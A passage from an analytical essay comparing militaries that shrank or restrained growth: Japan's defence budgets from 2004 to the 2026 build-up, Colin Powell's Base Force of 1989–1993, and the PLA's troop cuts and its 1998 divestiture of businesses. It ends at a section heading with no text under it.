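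The *National Defense Program Guidelines, FY 2005-* (Ministry of Defense of Japan, 2004), which the cabinet approved on 10 December 2004, set the ground force at 155,000, with about 600 tanks and about 600 large guns. The Finance Ministry had wanted to cut 40,000 posts but got a net cut of 5,000, all of it from the part-time reserve. The previous guidelines, from 1995, had provided for 145,000 regular soldiers and 15,000 reservists, and the new ones provided for 148,000 regulars and 7,000 reservists. Tanks were cut by about a third, from about 900.

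The five-year defence budget that accompanied the guidelines was 24.24 trillion yen, 920 billion yen (3.7 percent) less than its predecessor. *Defense policy to be overhauled* (The Japan Times Weekly, 2004) called this the first cut ever. The cabinet promised to modernize the forces "without expanding its size" and to restrict defence spending further.

In return, the forces gained missions and some equipment. The cabinet approved missile defences, including four specially equipped destroyers, and a squadron of refuelling and transport aircraft, which Japan had once avoided as too offensive. It also created a central organization for joint operations and ordered the forces to make peacekeeping abroad one of their priorities. A force that gives up old tanks for missile defences and overseas missions may not think it has shrunk. But the ground force took most of the cuts, and the maritime and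 air services received most of the new equipment.

The pattern continued in the next budget round. For fiscal 2006 the Defense Agency requested a rise of 1.2 percent, and the Finance Ministry proposed a cut of 0.9 percent. The cabinet was expected to approve the cut, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Defense budget snipped again* (2005). The proposal cut funding for tanks, fighter upgrades and ground troops and increased it for missile defence. The agency's request was about 2 percent higher than the ministry's proposal. Enthoven and Smith found a gap more than ten times as wide for the American services.

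The cabinet's summer ceiling kept budget requests low whatever Japanese officers wished, and a larger request would have had almost no chance, so the low requests do not establish that these officers wanted growth far less than American ones did. Japan's defence budget fell every year from 2003 to 2012. Chiefs who expected a cut and still asked for a little more wanted some growth, but how much they wanted cannot be inferred from the 1.2 percent increase they requested.

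### Why the country kept its forces small

Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about why Japan, which had one of the world's largest economies, did not build the armed forces it could afford. Berger attributes this restraint to a culture of antimilitarism. Defeat in 1945 discredited the Imperial Japanese Army, which many Japanese blamed for leading the country into a ruinous war. American occupiers and Japanese politicians then built that reaction into the constitution and the new institutions. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida offered the public a vision of Japan as a merchant nation that would grow rich and leave military power to others. These were political compromises in the 1950s, but later generations took them for granted.

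The political scientist Peter Katzenstein gives a similar account but emphasizes politics more. In his view, Japan fought over its identity until about 1960, and the side that put economic growth first won. He found no observable relation between Japan's changing position in the world and its security policy.

Realists, who explain what states do by power and threats, argue instead that an American guarantee made large Japanese forces unnecessary. On this view, successive governments contributed just enough to keep the Americans from leaving. Jennifer Lind, a realist, also disputes that Japan was militarily weak. She argues that, measured by total spending, it had become one of the world's foremost military powers, since 1 percent of a very large economy buys a great deal. If she is right, Japan is a weaker example of non-expansion than its reputation suggests, because its forces were small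 for the size of its economy but not compared with other countries' forces.

Miyashita (2006), in *Where do norms come from?*, accepts that antimilitarist norms mattered and concludes that the Japanese could sustain them because they felt safe. Defeat alone cannot explain the norms, because it did not turn France after Napoleon or Germany after 1918 against military force. Memories of the war do not explain Japanese opinion polls either. In the early 1950s, when those memories were freshest, more people favoured rearmament than opposed it, and the share who wanted nuclear weapons in 1955 was more than twice the share in 1981. The early 1950s were also frightening, because there was a war in Korea and Japan was barely armed. Support for a larger force rose again in the late 1960s and around 1980, when the American commitment to Asia looked shaky.

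He finds the same pattern in the Japan Socialist Party. For decades in opposition, it called for unarmed neutrality and the abolition of the Self-Defense Forces. In 1994 its leader became prime minister and within weeks accepted both the forces and the American alliance. By 2001 the party was back in opposition and again wanted to end the alliance and shrink the forces. The episode shows how much the party's convictions depended on whether it was in government. It is less clear whether the same holds for a whole electorate, since voters do not have to govern.

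In *Explaining Japanese Antimilitarism*, Izumikawa (2010) divides antimilitarism into pacifism, distrust of politicians who seemed to want to restore the prewar order, and fear that the alliance with the United States would draw Japan into American wars. He uses all three to explain both Japan's long reluctance to send troops abroad and its growing military activity after the late 1990s.

These accounts predict different responses to a growing threat. Berger expected change to remain slow and to provoke demonstrations, political confrontations and changes of government whenever it went against the culture. He thought a rapid shift was likely only after a direct attack on a Japanese city, or if the alliance collapsed just as a serious new threat appeared. A realist would expect spending to rise once the American guarantee could no longer cover the danger, even if values had not changed. On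 Miyashita's account, values would change too, because they depended on people feeling safe. On Izumikawa's, the response depends on what the threat makes people fear. Fear of being dragged into another country's war holds Japan back, but that fear can fade while the threat grows.

These explanations all account for why Japanese voters and governments wanted small forces, but none implies that officers did. Berger compares Japan with West Germany, which also had to keep a new army from repeating the past but chose a nearly opposite method. West Germany drafted ordinary citizens and trained its soldiers in democratic values, hoping the army would come to share society's outlook. Japan made some effort of that kind but relied mainly on isolating its forces socially and politically and surrounding them with bureaucratic controls. So even on the leading cultural account, Japan's civilians restrained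 the officers more than they changed their views. Van Evera lists isolation from civilian society among the conditions that breed militarism, which makes Japan's method risky on his theory. Its success is therefore evidence that the controls worked, not that officers had stopped wanting to expand.

### The build-up since 2022

In December 2022 Fumio Kishida's government adopted three security documents, among them a plan to spend 43 trillion yen on defence over the five years from fiscal 2023, up from about 27.5 trillion in the previous five-year plan. Japan also decided to buy missiles that can hit bases in another country, which requires a very loose reading of its exclusively defensive posture. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and Chinese missiles had landed in waters near Japan in August.

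Kishida's government set a goal of spending 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defense by fiscal 2027. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, moved the goal up to fiscal 2025, and a supplementary budget met it. The 2 percent figure includes related items such as the coast guard and is a share of 2022 GDP, so the share of current GDP is lower. Takaichi also decided to replace the three security documents a year early and adopt a new spending plan for fiscal 2027 to 2031.

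The new plan set off a much larger version of the 2004 dispute. The Defense Ministry asked for 70 to 80 trillion yen, and in early November 2026 the Finance Ministry offered 50 to 60 trillion. The Straits Times' *Japan warns arms suppliers of deep order cuts* (2026) reports that officials told contractors to expect cuts of up to half in planned purchases of some missiles and aircraft. AsiaOne's *Japan eyeing $451b five-year defence plan, below military's wishes, Asahi reports* (2026) reports that some defense officials and lawmakers had already used the 80 trillion figure in negotiations with those contractors. It gave the government's likely figure in late November as 56.3 trillion.

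On 5 December, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026) that the government was considering an even higher figure, up to 70 trillion yen, after pressure from the ruling parties, and that Takaichi would decide soon. Some of the rise may come from accounting, because one proposal would count coast guard and economic security spending in the total. The government had not yet adopted the revised documents, which it planned to complete by the end of the month.

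The Defense Ministry requested 17 to 33 percent more than 60 trillion yen, the top of the Finance Ministry's range. Two decades earlier, the gap had been about 2 percent. On its face, this is what the asking model predicts for an organization that had always wanted more and asked for it once it had the chance.

There is some direct evidence that the Defense Ministry asked for more because it saw a chance to get it. An article on a Chinese news site, *日本大扩军计划遭遇当头一棒* (凤凰网, 2026), relays an account from a Japanese government insider. According to the insider, the ministry raised its estimate because it judged that it could win a large increase, given that Takaichi wanted a strong Japan and her chief cabinet secretary was a former defense minister. The prime minister's office soon disappointed it. If the insider was right, the request depended partly on who was in office, and not only on the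 military threat from China. However, the account is secondhand and comes from a single anonymous source.

The same article says that the ministry also had China and North Korea in mind, and there was real pressure from rising prices and a falling yen. The 43 trillion yen of the 2022 plan was worth about 320 billion dollars when the government adopted it. Xinhua's *Japan plans to raise defense spending to 60 tln yen* (2026) put 60 trillion at about 376 billion dollars, so a rise of 40 percent in yen is only about 18 percent in dollars. The dollar figure matters a good deal because the force buys American fighters and missiles. But The Jakarta Post's *Japan considers doubling defense spending over next five years* (2026) valued the ministry's own request at 457 to 508 billion dollars, at least 40 percent above the old plan even in dollars. The weak yen therefore explains part of the request,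 but it is much harder to tell how much of the rest comes from a growing threat and how much from a long-suppressed wish to expand.

The build-up is awkward for the cultural account. Berger said in advance that a major change of policy without demonstrations, confrontations or changes of government would refute him. There has been some resistance. Xinhua reports repeated rallies in 2026, though it is the state news agency of China, which Japan is arming against, and has reason to exaggerate them. Mass protests over the American alliance helped force a prime minister from office in 1960, but nothing comparable has stopped the spending. Neither of the shocks that Berger thought a rapid shift would require has occurred. But he was writing in the 1990s, and a change that has taken a generation may not count as rapid.

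Realists can explain the build-up more easily than the years before it. From 2003 to 2012, Japan cut its defence budget while China's grew quickly and North Korea tested nuclear weapons. Realists can answer that the American guarantee looked solid then and looks less so now that Washington is urging its allies to spend 3.5 percent of national product. Miyashita's view that pacifism weakens as people feel less safe fits both periods reasonably well. Izumikawa's explanation does too, but it combines several factors, which always makes it easier to fit an explanation to the evidence.

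By late 2026 the most effective opposition to the larger defence budget was about revenue. Takaichi had promised to cut the sales tax on food, which would cost 4.3 trillion yen a year, and was reportedly reluctant to raise other taxes for defence. The Finance Ministry argued that the country could not afford a steeper increase. The ministry has kept its control over the budget, even though the 1 percent ceiling and much of the exclusively defensive posture are gone.

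### Who led the change

Politicians led the increase in defence spending. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955, put the 2 percent figure in its 2021 election programme, a year before Kishida's government adopted it. In 2026 the party also drew up proposals for Japan's new strategic documents and submitted them to Takaichi in June, according to China Military Online's *Japan's rush to revise its three strategic documents* (2026). When the Finance Ministry's offer became known, the loudest complaints came from lawmakers. Jiji Press's *Japan Ruling Bloc Demands Defense Spending of 70 T. Yen or More* (2026) quotes one who called the government's figure of around 60 trillion yen "an actual reduction", because 16.8 trillion yen of instalments on earlier purchases would fall due from fiscal 2027.

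The Defense Ministry pushed in the same direction. But it is made up of civilians and officers under an elected minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, and news reports attribute the request to the ministry or to "defence officials". Nobody has shown how much of the 80 trillion yen came from the uniformed staffs. A 2015 law gave the service chiefs equal standing with the ministry's senior civilians in advising the minister. That removed one restraint on the officers some years before the requests grew, and they may well have used their new access to ask for more. Politicians and civilian officials may also have decided to spend more, with officers only supplying the lists of what to fund.

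Civilians were mostly responsible for keeping Japan's forces small, and they are mostly responsible for expanding them now. Officers resisted cuts to their posts in 2004, their agency asked for slightly more money than it could expect to get, and at least some officers would have liked conscription. This is enough to show that Japanese officers cared about the size of their forces, but not that they had a strong drive to expand them. Such a drive would be hard to detect, because requests had to pass through so many civilians before anyone outside the system could see them.

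## The American Base Force, 1989–1993

General Colin Powell became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the American military, in October 1989. As the Cold War ended, he proposed cutting the armed forces by about a quarter under a plan he called the Base Force. He took it to the President before the Secretary of Defense had endorsed it and before telling the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. On the surface, this looks like one of the clearest cases of a military choosing to shrink.

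Snider (1993), in *Strategy, Forces and Budgets*, uses documents and interviews with the people involved to describe the change planned from 1990 to 1995. Counting reserves, the Army would go from 28 divisions to 18 (a 36 percent cut), the Navy from 545 ships to 451 (17 percent), and the Air Force from 36 tactical fighter wings to 26 (28 percent). Active-duty personnel would fall from 2.1 million to about 1.6 million.

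Official historians have published a good deal of what American officers told one another in private during these years, so much more is known about what they wanted than about what Japanese officers wanted. Two groups of officers matter here. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the services and a chairman who runs no service. The Joint Staff, made up of officers on loan from all the services, works for the chairman.

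### A forecast of deep cuts

The plan began with a budget forecast. In autumn 1988, budget analysts on the Joint Staff talked to congressional staff and officials in the President's budget office. According to *The Development of the Base Force, 1989-1992* (Jaffe 1993), the analysts then expected defence funding to fall by about 25 percent in real terms over five years, while the Secretary of Defense's office expected about 10 percent.

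In October the analysts began what they called the Quiet Study, a closely held review of what to cut. They looked for forces that would not decide a global war, had ageing equipment, or were growing faster than the Soviet threat. They assumed that American strategy would stay the same. These officers started planning a smaller force because they expected less money, before anyone had decided that the country needed less defence.

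In February 1989 they asked Powell's predecessor, Admiral William Crowe, to approve their guidelines. Crowe did not act on them. He believed that pursuing reductions before the President had changed the strategy would invite further budget cuts.

Major General George Lee Butler, the deputy head of the Joint Staff's strategy directorate, had both Soviet decline and tighter budgets in mind when he recommended a pre-emptive cut. By 1988 he had concluded that the Cold War was over and that communism had failed, and a visit to the Soviet Union that autumn persuaded him that the country was in even worse condition than he had realized. In September he also warned the Air Force's headquarters staff that tighter budgets would lead to a major restructuring, and that forces which did not restructure themselves would have reductions forced on them.

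### Powell and the law of 1986

Powell had met Soviet leaders as President Reagan's national security adviser, and by the end of 1988 he was convinced that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were real. He also remembered the Army's reduction after Vietnam, which he had helped plan as a lieutenant colonel. That cut of nearly 50 percent took money from training, support and equipment and left what officers call a hollow force, with units that exist on paper but are not ready to fight. In May 1989 he told Army generals that the Soviet "bear looks benign" and that the public would be reluctant to pay for forces to fight it.

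On 6 November 1989, three days before East Germany opened the Berlin Wall, Powell gave his staff notes on the world he expected in 1994. He predicted a united Germany, the end of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and a Soviet military half its 1989 size. He also proposed cutting the Army from 760,000 active soldiers to 525,000, the Navy from 587,000 sailors to 400,000 and the Marine Corps from 197,000 to between 125,000 and 150,000. His staff then prepared a briefing that proposed smaller cuts.

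Powell could push such a plan through because of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Before the act, the Joint Chiefs gave advice as a body, and the services could delay the Joint Staff's papers or force compromises in them. A plan to shrink every service would have needed the consent of the officers with the most to lose from it. The act made the chairman alone the principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary of Defense, and gave him control of the Joint Staff. It also let him propose alternatives to the services' budgets and decide when to consult the chiefs.

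Powell briefed President George H. W. Bush on 15 November and told the chiefs a week later that they had to accept cuts. He never asked them to vote on the Base Force. The law allowed a chairman to override the services, but he had to be willing to do so. Crowe had held the same powers for three years and, by Snider's account, left many of them unused.

### How the services responded

General Carl Vuono, the Army's chief of staff, thought Powell's numbers were so low that they needed rethinking. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, said nothing when Powell briefed the chiefs in February 1990, even when asked a deliberately provocative question about what the capital ship of the next century would be. At a meeting in May, one participant noticed a "pained look" on the chiefs' faces. They believed that Powell was usurping their right to plan their own forces.

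The Army had been preparing a smaller reduction of its own. *The Army Command Post and Defense Reshaping, 1987–1997* (Sherry 2008) describes a study group, code-named Antaeus, that met quietly for most of 1989. The group recommended cutting the Army from 18 active divisions to a "floor" of 15, with 640,000 soldiers. The Army's planners were willing to accept a smaller army, but they hoped that anticipating the next strategy would win them a larger share of a shrinking budget. The Army was forecast to receive 27 to 28 percent of the money, against 34 percent for the Navy.

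By 1990 the Army was offering to shrink to 14 active divisions by 1997, but the final plan called for 12 by 1995. Vuono gave way late in 1990, partly because keeping more soldiers on less money would have produced another hollow force.

The evidence on the Air Force is mixed. An editor's note to *The Base Force* (Jaffe, 2000), a set of excerpts from the official history, states that all four service chiefs opposed the cuts. But General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief until mid-1990, told Snider that his service had basically supported the plan and could even have accepted a 40 percent cut in conventional forces if it were spread over seven or eight years. Welch was speaking in 1993, when the cuts looked wise. Jaffe, who used working papers from the time, reports that Welch strongly opposed the plan until Powell added to the bomber force. The Air Force had already given up fighter wings to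 pay for new aircraft, so both accounts fit a service that would trade numbers for the weapons it valued most, as Van Evera would predict.

Trost had visited the Soviet Union in October 1989 and returned convinced that its navy was still modernizing. General Alfred Gray, the commandant of the Marine Corps, argued that the number of Marines the country needed depended on geography, not the Soviet threat, so the end of the Cold War was no reason to have fewer. He wanted 180,000, Powell offered 150,000, and they agreed on 159,000 that August, though Gray kept resisting. The Army stressed small wars and unstable regions. All of these arguments favoured the service that made them, though they may have been right.

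Trost's successor, Admiral Frank Kelso, was more willing to accept the Base Force. He thought it could serve as an "anchor" against pressure for further reductions.

### Cheney's terms

Richard Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that the Soviet threat had shrunk as much as Powell believed. He let Powell develop the plan while Paul Wolfowitz, his under secretary for policy, ran a separate study of several possible futures, including one with a dangerous Soviet Union. Wolfowitz's staff arrived at nearly the same force but wanted to reach it in 1997, three years later than Powell then proposed, so that the government could stop the cuts if events in Moscow went badly. They also wanted to keep the means of rebuilding a larger force. Cheney endorsed the Base Force with both provisions in June 1990.

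He was under pressure from Congress by then. That spring Senator Sam Nunn, an influential supporter of defence spending, had set out his own strategy and proposed faster cuts. Cheney later said he had wanted to "get on top of the debate" and define its terms.

The plan Cheney showed congressional negotiators on 19 June cut forces by 25 percent but the defence budget by only 10 percent. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that a cut in forces of that size should save 17 to 27 percent, depending partly on whether the Pentagon also slowed its purchases of new weapons. Cheney had assumed no slowdown. If bureaus care most about their budgets, as Niskanen thought, this was a fairly good offer for the Pentagon, because it cut the budget by a much smaller percentage than the forces.

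Bush announced the reduction on 2 August 1990, hours after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Pentagon went ahead even though the war might have given it an excuse to drop the plan. Budget negotiators agreed to fund the war separately, and in November, while American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia, Cheney ordered the services to carry out the cuts. In 1992 Congress kept the reserves larger than the Pentagon had requested because members wanted to protect jobs in their districts.

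### The Bottom-Up Review

Powell chose the name Base Force to suggest a floor, and he said in public that the country "dare not go" below it. As early as August 1990, he told senior commanders that budget pressure had turned that floor into a ceiling.

In early 1992, just after the Soviet Union dissolved, Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed several smaller forces. His preferred option would have removed another 233,000 people. Powell called Aspin's ideas "fundamentally flawed". Aspin had also estimated how much air power another war like Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, would take. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003), General Merrill McPeak, the new head of the Air Force, dismissed the figure as "Desert Drizzle".

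Bill Clinton won the presidency that November and made Aspin his Secretary of Defense. On 27 March 1993 Aspin announced a further $131.7 billion in budget cuts and said a Bottom-Up Review would determine what forces the remaining money could buy. Three days later Powell testified beside him in Congress and gave up the minimum of 1.6 million troops. He said there had been "a passing of the baton", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Powell Embraces Lower Troop Threshold*. He called the first year's cut "prudent" but reserved judgement on the later ones.

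The review, which Aspin published in October, cut the Army from 12 active divisions to 10 and the Air Force from 26 active and reserve fighter wings to 20. By Sherry's count, which differs from Snider's, the Navy went from 432 ships to 346. The table compares active-duty numbers from Powell's November 1989 notes with Sherry's figures for the two later plans.

| Service | Powell's notes, 1989 | Base Force | Bottom-Up Review |
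|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 525,000 | 535,000 | 495,000 |
| Navy | 400,000 | 502,000 | 394,100 |
| Marine Corps | 125,000–150,000 | 159,000 | 174,000 |
| Air Force | undecided | 436,000 | 390,388 |

Powell's notes did not yet include a number for the Air Force. For the other three services, they add up to between 1.05 and 1.075 million people, compared with 1.196 million in the Base Force and 1.063 million in the Bottom-Up Review. Powell's public minimum was therefore at least 120,000 people above his private figure, and Aspin's total fell within Powell's original range.

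The services objected to the review and then complied. Army planners calculated that each of the review's two regional wars would take seven divisions, but the review allowed four or five. They also complained that the Joint Staff's computer model, built for a war in Europe, could simulate little except head-on attrition. The Army's leaders grudgingly accepted the cut in return for promises of more transport aircraft and ships, better munitions and money to keep units ready. The Marines argued that with 159,000 people their combat troops would spend 65 percent of their time deployed or training in the field, and they won 15,000 more.

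Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, argues that the resulting force was too small for its tasks and operated in the 1990s at four times the Cold War pace. Even allowing for that bias, the decade was busier than planners had expected, and some of the chiefs' resistance was probably sound professional advice.

### Sincere judgement or pre-emptive cut

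Powell may have proposed the Base Force because he thought the threat had gone, or because he wanted to protect most of the force from deeper cuts by Congress. Jaffe's history contains evidence for both motives. The chairman's history office produced it and Powell wrote the foreword, so it is likely to favor him, but it also records remarks that make the plan look like a bargaining position.

The best evidence that Powell was sincere is in his notes, where he predicted the Soviet retreat before the Berlin Wall opened and proposed deeper cuts than his staff did. In the spring of 1990 he still wanted larger cuts than those in his own briefing, but he did not want to stir up more resistance. An officer who simply wanted to keep the forces large would have privately favored a larger force than he proposed, as Marshall did in 1944. Powell's plan also took more from the Army, in which he had spent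 his career, than from the Navy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because his low figures also reflected his guess about future budgets.

The case for a pre-emptive cut rests on the Quiet Study, which assumed no change in strategy, and on Butler's warning. Like Butler, Powell believed after the Wall fell that Congress and the President's budget office would impose reductions if the military did not plan them rationally. One service chief told Snider that the chiefs supported a 25 percent cut because, if Cheney had offered 40 percent, Congress would have "pocketed" it and asked for more.

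Suppose, for example, that an organization that offers no cuts faces an 80 percent chance of a 40 percent cut, and otherwise no cut. Its expected loss is 32 percent. If it offers a 25 percent cut, and there is a 30 percent chance that Congress cuts 40 percent anyway, its expected loss is 25 + 0.3 × 15 = 29.5 percent, so it should make the offer. If the offer encourages Congress to seek more and that chance is 60 percent instead, the expected loss is 34 percent and it should offer nothing. Crowe feared that an offer would invite more cuts, and Powell feared what Congress would do without one, so they could have disagreed about whether to make an offer even if they wanted exactly the same thing.

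Powell's justification for the floor also made it hard to lower. He based the force on what a superpower needs, and those needs do not obviously shrink when an enemy disappears. In February 1990 he told commanders that he would not base it on any particular threat, since nobody could predict where the country might have to fight. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and a few weeks later Powell was still defending his minimum against Aspin. In the same years the services were looking for new work, including drug patrols. But Powell and Cheney also had reasons to fear cutting too far. Cheney liked to quote a 1948 report by the first Secretary of Defense that regretted the demobilization of 1945.

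The chiefs' eventual support for the Base Force is best explained as an attempt to pre-empt deeper cuts, because they resisted for months and agreed when they saw that their own budgets would not survive. Powell seems to have sincerely believed that the forces should be much smaller, and then to have set his public minimum with Congress in mind. His retreat in 1993 is weak evidence of his motives, because he could have accepted a lower number either because he thought the threat had gone or because he had lost the argument and was obeying his new civilian superiors.

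### Why the proposal came from the joint staff

The Joint Staff had much less to lose from the Base Force than the services did. A service that gives up divisions or ships loses senior posts, but the size of the Joint Staff hardly depends on how many divisions the Army has. Under Niskanen's theory, the services therefore had a motive to resist the cuts, but the Joint Staff had almost none.

The Joint Staff stood to gain influence by designing a smaller force. The services were used to submitting rival budget programmes, and Powell wanted to replace that competition with his own guidance on priorities. The director of the Joint Staff believed it was also competing with the Secretary of Defense's office to write the new strategy. The Base Force therefore shows that an organization can seek power without seeking more troops, but it does not show that an organization can lack a drive for power.

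Officers who joined the Joint Staff stayed loyal to their own services. While they were working on the plan, Powell turned down both the vice chairman, an admiral who wanted two production lines for submarines, and Butler, an Air Force general who wanted more B-2 bombers. Butler wanted the bombers even though he had warned the services to restructure before others did it for them.

Powell was the first chairman to have served as national security adviser, and he had seen from the White House that the military's proposals often did not meet policymakers' needs. That experience may explain his willingness to cut better than the chairmanship does, since Crowe had the same legal powers as chairman and some of the same staff studies, but had not pursued the cuts.

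## China's army: troop cuts and the surrender of its businesses

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's ground force, navy, air force and missile force, shrank from 4.2 million members in 1985 to about 2 million by the end of 2017. It answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which the party leader usually chairs. China has no competitive elections and no free press, so its leaders faced nothing like the letters and demonstrations that sped up American demobilization in 1945. They announced four large cuts anyway, and in 1998 they ordered the PLA to give up its commercial businesses. Meanwhile the PLA's budget grew enormously, so whether it counts as a force that did not expand depends on the measure.

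### Four rounds of cuts

The first and largest cut followed a change of strategy. Gearin (2019), in *PLA Force Reductions*, explains that the PLA had planned to lure an invader deep into China. Once the party had put economic growth first, it could no longer accept a plan that gave an enemy the country's most valuable territory. It also wanted the army's money and labour for the civilian economy. According to official figures in China Daily (2005), the PLA had 4.238 million people in 1985, 3.235 million in 1987 and 3.199 million in 1990. The table gives all four rounds of cuts and the number of group armies (the ground force's main large formations) that the PLA disbanded in each.

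| Announced | Planned cut | Size afterwards | Group armies disbanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,000,000 | 3.2 million | 11 |
| 1997 | 500,000 | 2.5 million | 3 |
| 2003 | 200,000 | 2.3 million | 3 |
| 2015 | 300,000 | 2 million | 5 |

The ground force took most of the troop cuts. In the 1980s the navy, air force and missile force gained people and money while the PLA as a whole shrank. *The Biggest Loser in Chinese Military Reforms* (Blasko, 2019) reports that in the 1997 round the ground force lost 18.6 percent of its 2.2 million people, the air force 12.6 percent, the navy 11.4 percent and the missile force 2.9 percent. By 2018 the ground force was 55 percent smaller than in 1997.

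After 1997, many soldiers from disbanded PLA units stayed in uniform by joining the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that keeps order at home and has its own budget. Gearin gives no number for these transfers, but they mean that China's armed personnel fell by less than the announced 500,000. He considers the 2003 round more genuine because no ground troops moved to the police. According to Xinhua (2006), that round removed more than 130,000 posts from the ground force and more than 60,000 people from regional and provincial headquarters. Even so, the government's plan for it, in China Daily's *China's National Defense in 2004* (2004), called for giving some officers' posts to sergeants and civilian employees, so the work in those posts would continue. Gearin thinks that in the 2015 round the top headquarters mostly moved staff from one office to another.

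More than 200,000 of the 500,000 people cut after 1997 were officers. Van Evera's theory predicts that officers will resist such cuts hardest, because they cannot sell their skills elsewhere. But the political scientist Shaoguang Wang reports in *The Military Expenditure of China, 1989-1998* that demobilized officers kept their salaries, which their new civilian employers had to pay. They therefore had less to lose than American officers would have, and if they accepted the cuts more calmly, this may be one reason.

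### How the PLA went into business

Chinese soldiers had run farms and workshops to support themselves since the late 1920s. In 1985, the year of the million-man cut, the party also allowed the PLA to trade for profit, in effect offering it financial autonomy instead of funding. Military budgets had been falling, and Cheung describes the businesses in *China's Entrepreneurial Army* as a way to make up the shortfall.

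The PLA was soon running hotels, trading companies, an airline and drug factories. Its firms paid 9 percent tax on their profits, while local companies paid 33 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Military-Owned Businesses* estimates that there were about 20,000 PLA companies at the peak in 1993 and between 10,000 and 15,000 in 1998. A Western official quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese Army's 'Private' Business* put the number at 25,000 to 30,000. The highest estimates may include weapons manufacturers. Wang points out that these manufacturers answered to government ministries, although people often attribute them to the PLA.

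Wang puts profits at 2.4 billion yuan in 1987, 6 billion in 1993 and 4 to 6 billion in 1997. The 1993 profits equalled 14 percent of the published defence budget, and the 1997 profits at most 7 percent. These figures are probably too low. The political scientist James Mulvenon, whose *Soldiers of Fortune* is the other main study, found from internal audits that managers tried to appear to break even. In testimony printed in the U.S.-China Commission's *China's Budget Issues and the Role of the PLA in the Economy* (2001), he explained that a firm with a visible profit had to pay tax on it and meet a higher target the next year, so managers kept two or more sets of books.

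Much of the hidden money went to individual officers, not to the PLA. Such personal greed is not an organizational drive, and it can work against one, because an officer who is smuggling cars has less time to train troops or build up his service.

### The order of 1998

The party first tried to curb the businesses in 1989. A year later Jiang Zemin, the party leader and chairman of the Central Military Commission, reportedly suggested that the PLA should rely on state funding alone, but the leadership judged this impractical. At the end of 1993 the party imposed stricter limits, barring combat units from all business except farming and similar sidelines. In May 1997 it decided to end the PLA's commercial activity, with the main transfers to begin in May 2000.

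Smuggling during the Asian financial crisis brought the date forward. In mid-1998 oil cost 1,500 yuan a ton inside China and 900 yuan on the world market, so smugglers could gain up to 600 yuan a ton. Military units had ships, docks and licence plates that customs officers hesitated to challenge. Mulvenon (2003), in *To Get Rich Is Unprofessional*, gives two versions of what happened next. In one, Jiang lost his temper over a report on six military and police companies, the worst of which were smuggling oil. In the other, Premier Zhu Rongji accused a company owned by the PLA's political department of evading 50 million yuan in taxes, the generals took offence, and Jiang stepped in to support Zhu.

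On 22 July 1998 Jiang ordered the PLA and the armed police to stop all commercial activities. State television showed him that evening with the top generals beside him. By the government's 15 December deadline, the two forces had reportedly transferred 2,937 firms to civilian authorities and closed 3,928.

### What the units kept

Another 8,000 to 10,000 enterprises, more than half of the total, stayed with the military. Most were small farms and workshops that supported soldiers and their families, which the order was never meant to remove. The party allowed the military to continue production but not commerce, which meant anything that involved dealing with customers. But it made exceptions. The air force kept its airline because remote towns protested that they would otherwise be cut off, and the PLA kept many telecommunications businesses because they helped it acquire technology for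 its own networks.

Units also found ways around the order. Some gave up their bankrupt firms but hid the profitable ones or moved those to institutions that nobody was inspecting. Others had firms reclassified as civilian or passed them to officers' relatives. An audit in early 1999 found that the military had held back about 15 percent of its businesses. In Guangzhou, the office that ran a military fibre-optic network formally came under the provincial government, but it remained essentially military and kept negotiating leases with Chinese and foreign companies.

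The party did not close the remaining gaps for many years. In November 2015 it announced a three-year phase-out of the PLA's "paid services", such as treating civilians in military hospitals and renting out warehouses. Mulvenon's article on that order, published by the Hoover Institution, is titled *PLA Divestiture 2.0: "We Mean It This Time"*.

Mulvenon (2001) reports in *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations* that the senior leadership and the combat units supported the divestiture order, while logistics officers, business managers and regional commands resisted it. The logistics department lost more than 82 percent of its enterprises. Officers' views of the order thus depended largely on what they stood to lose, much as the American services resisted the Base Force while the Joint Staff promoted it.

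### What the PLA got in return

Compensation can make an organization give up something it would otherwise defend. The PLA's leaders agreed to the order on the understanding that the state budget would replace the lost income, then argued with the government about the amount. American diplomats told the Wall Street Journal that the government had offered about $1.2 billion and the military had demanded $24 billion. The larger sum was nearly twice the published defence budget for 1999 at the exchange rate of the time, so it was either an opening bid or a rumour. Hong Kong newspapers reported figures of 15 to 50 billion yuan a year.

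The 1999 budget included about 3 billion yuan to compensate the PLA for its businesses. Officers complained that the civilians had duped them, but Mulvenon found some evidence that the government had based the sum on the PLA's own estimate of its profits, 3.5 billion yuan, which the logistics department had kept low to reduce its taxes. For example, if an army's firms earn 10 billion yuan a year and declare only 4 billion, they save 540 million in tax at a rate of 9 percent. If the government then takes the firms and replaces only the declared profits, the army loses 6 billion a year.

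The payment also went to different people from those who had earned the income. A regional command that owned a hotel had been able to spend the profits itself, but now it had to trust that money from Beijing would reach it through several layers of headquarters, an arrangement Mulvenon calls "the trickle-down theory of PLA economics". The leadership tried to reassure the ranks with pay rises of 10 to 25 percent in the autumn of 1998. The exchange may have increased the power of the generals in Beijing over their subordinates, because the generals would distribute the new money.

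The dispute eased after May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. The government was drawing up long-term budgets at the time, and Mulvenon's interviews suggest that it gave the PLA considerably more money than it had planned. The PLA may also have received payments outside the published budget, but nobody has been able to trace them.

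### Fewer soldiers, more money

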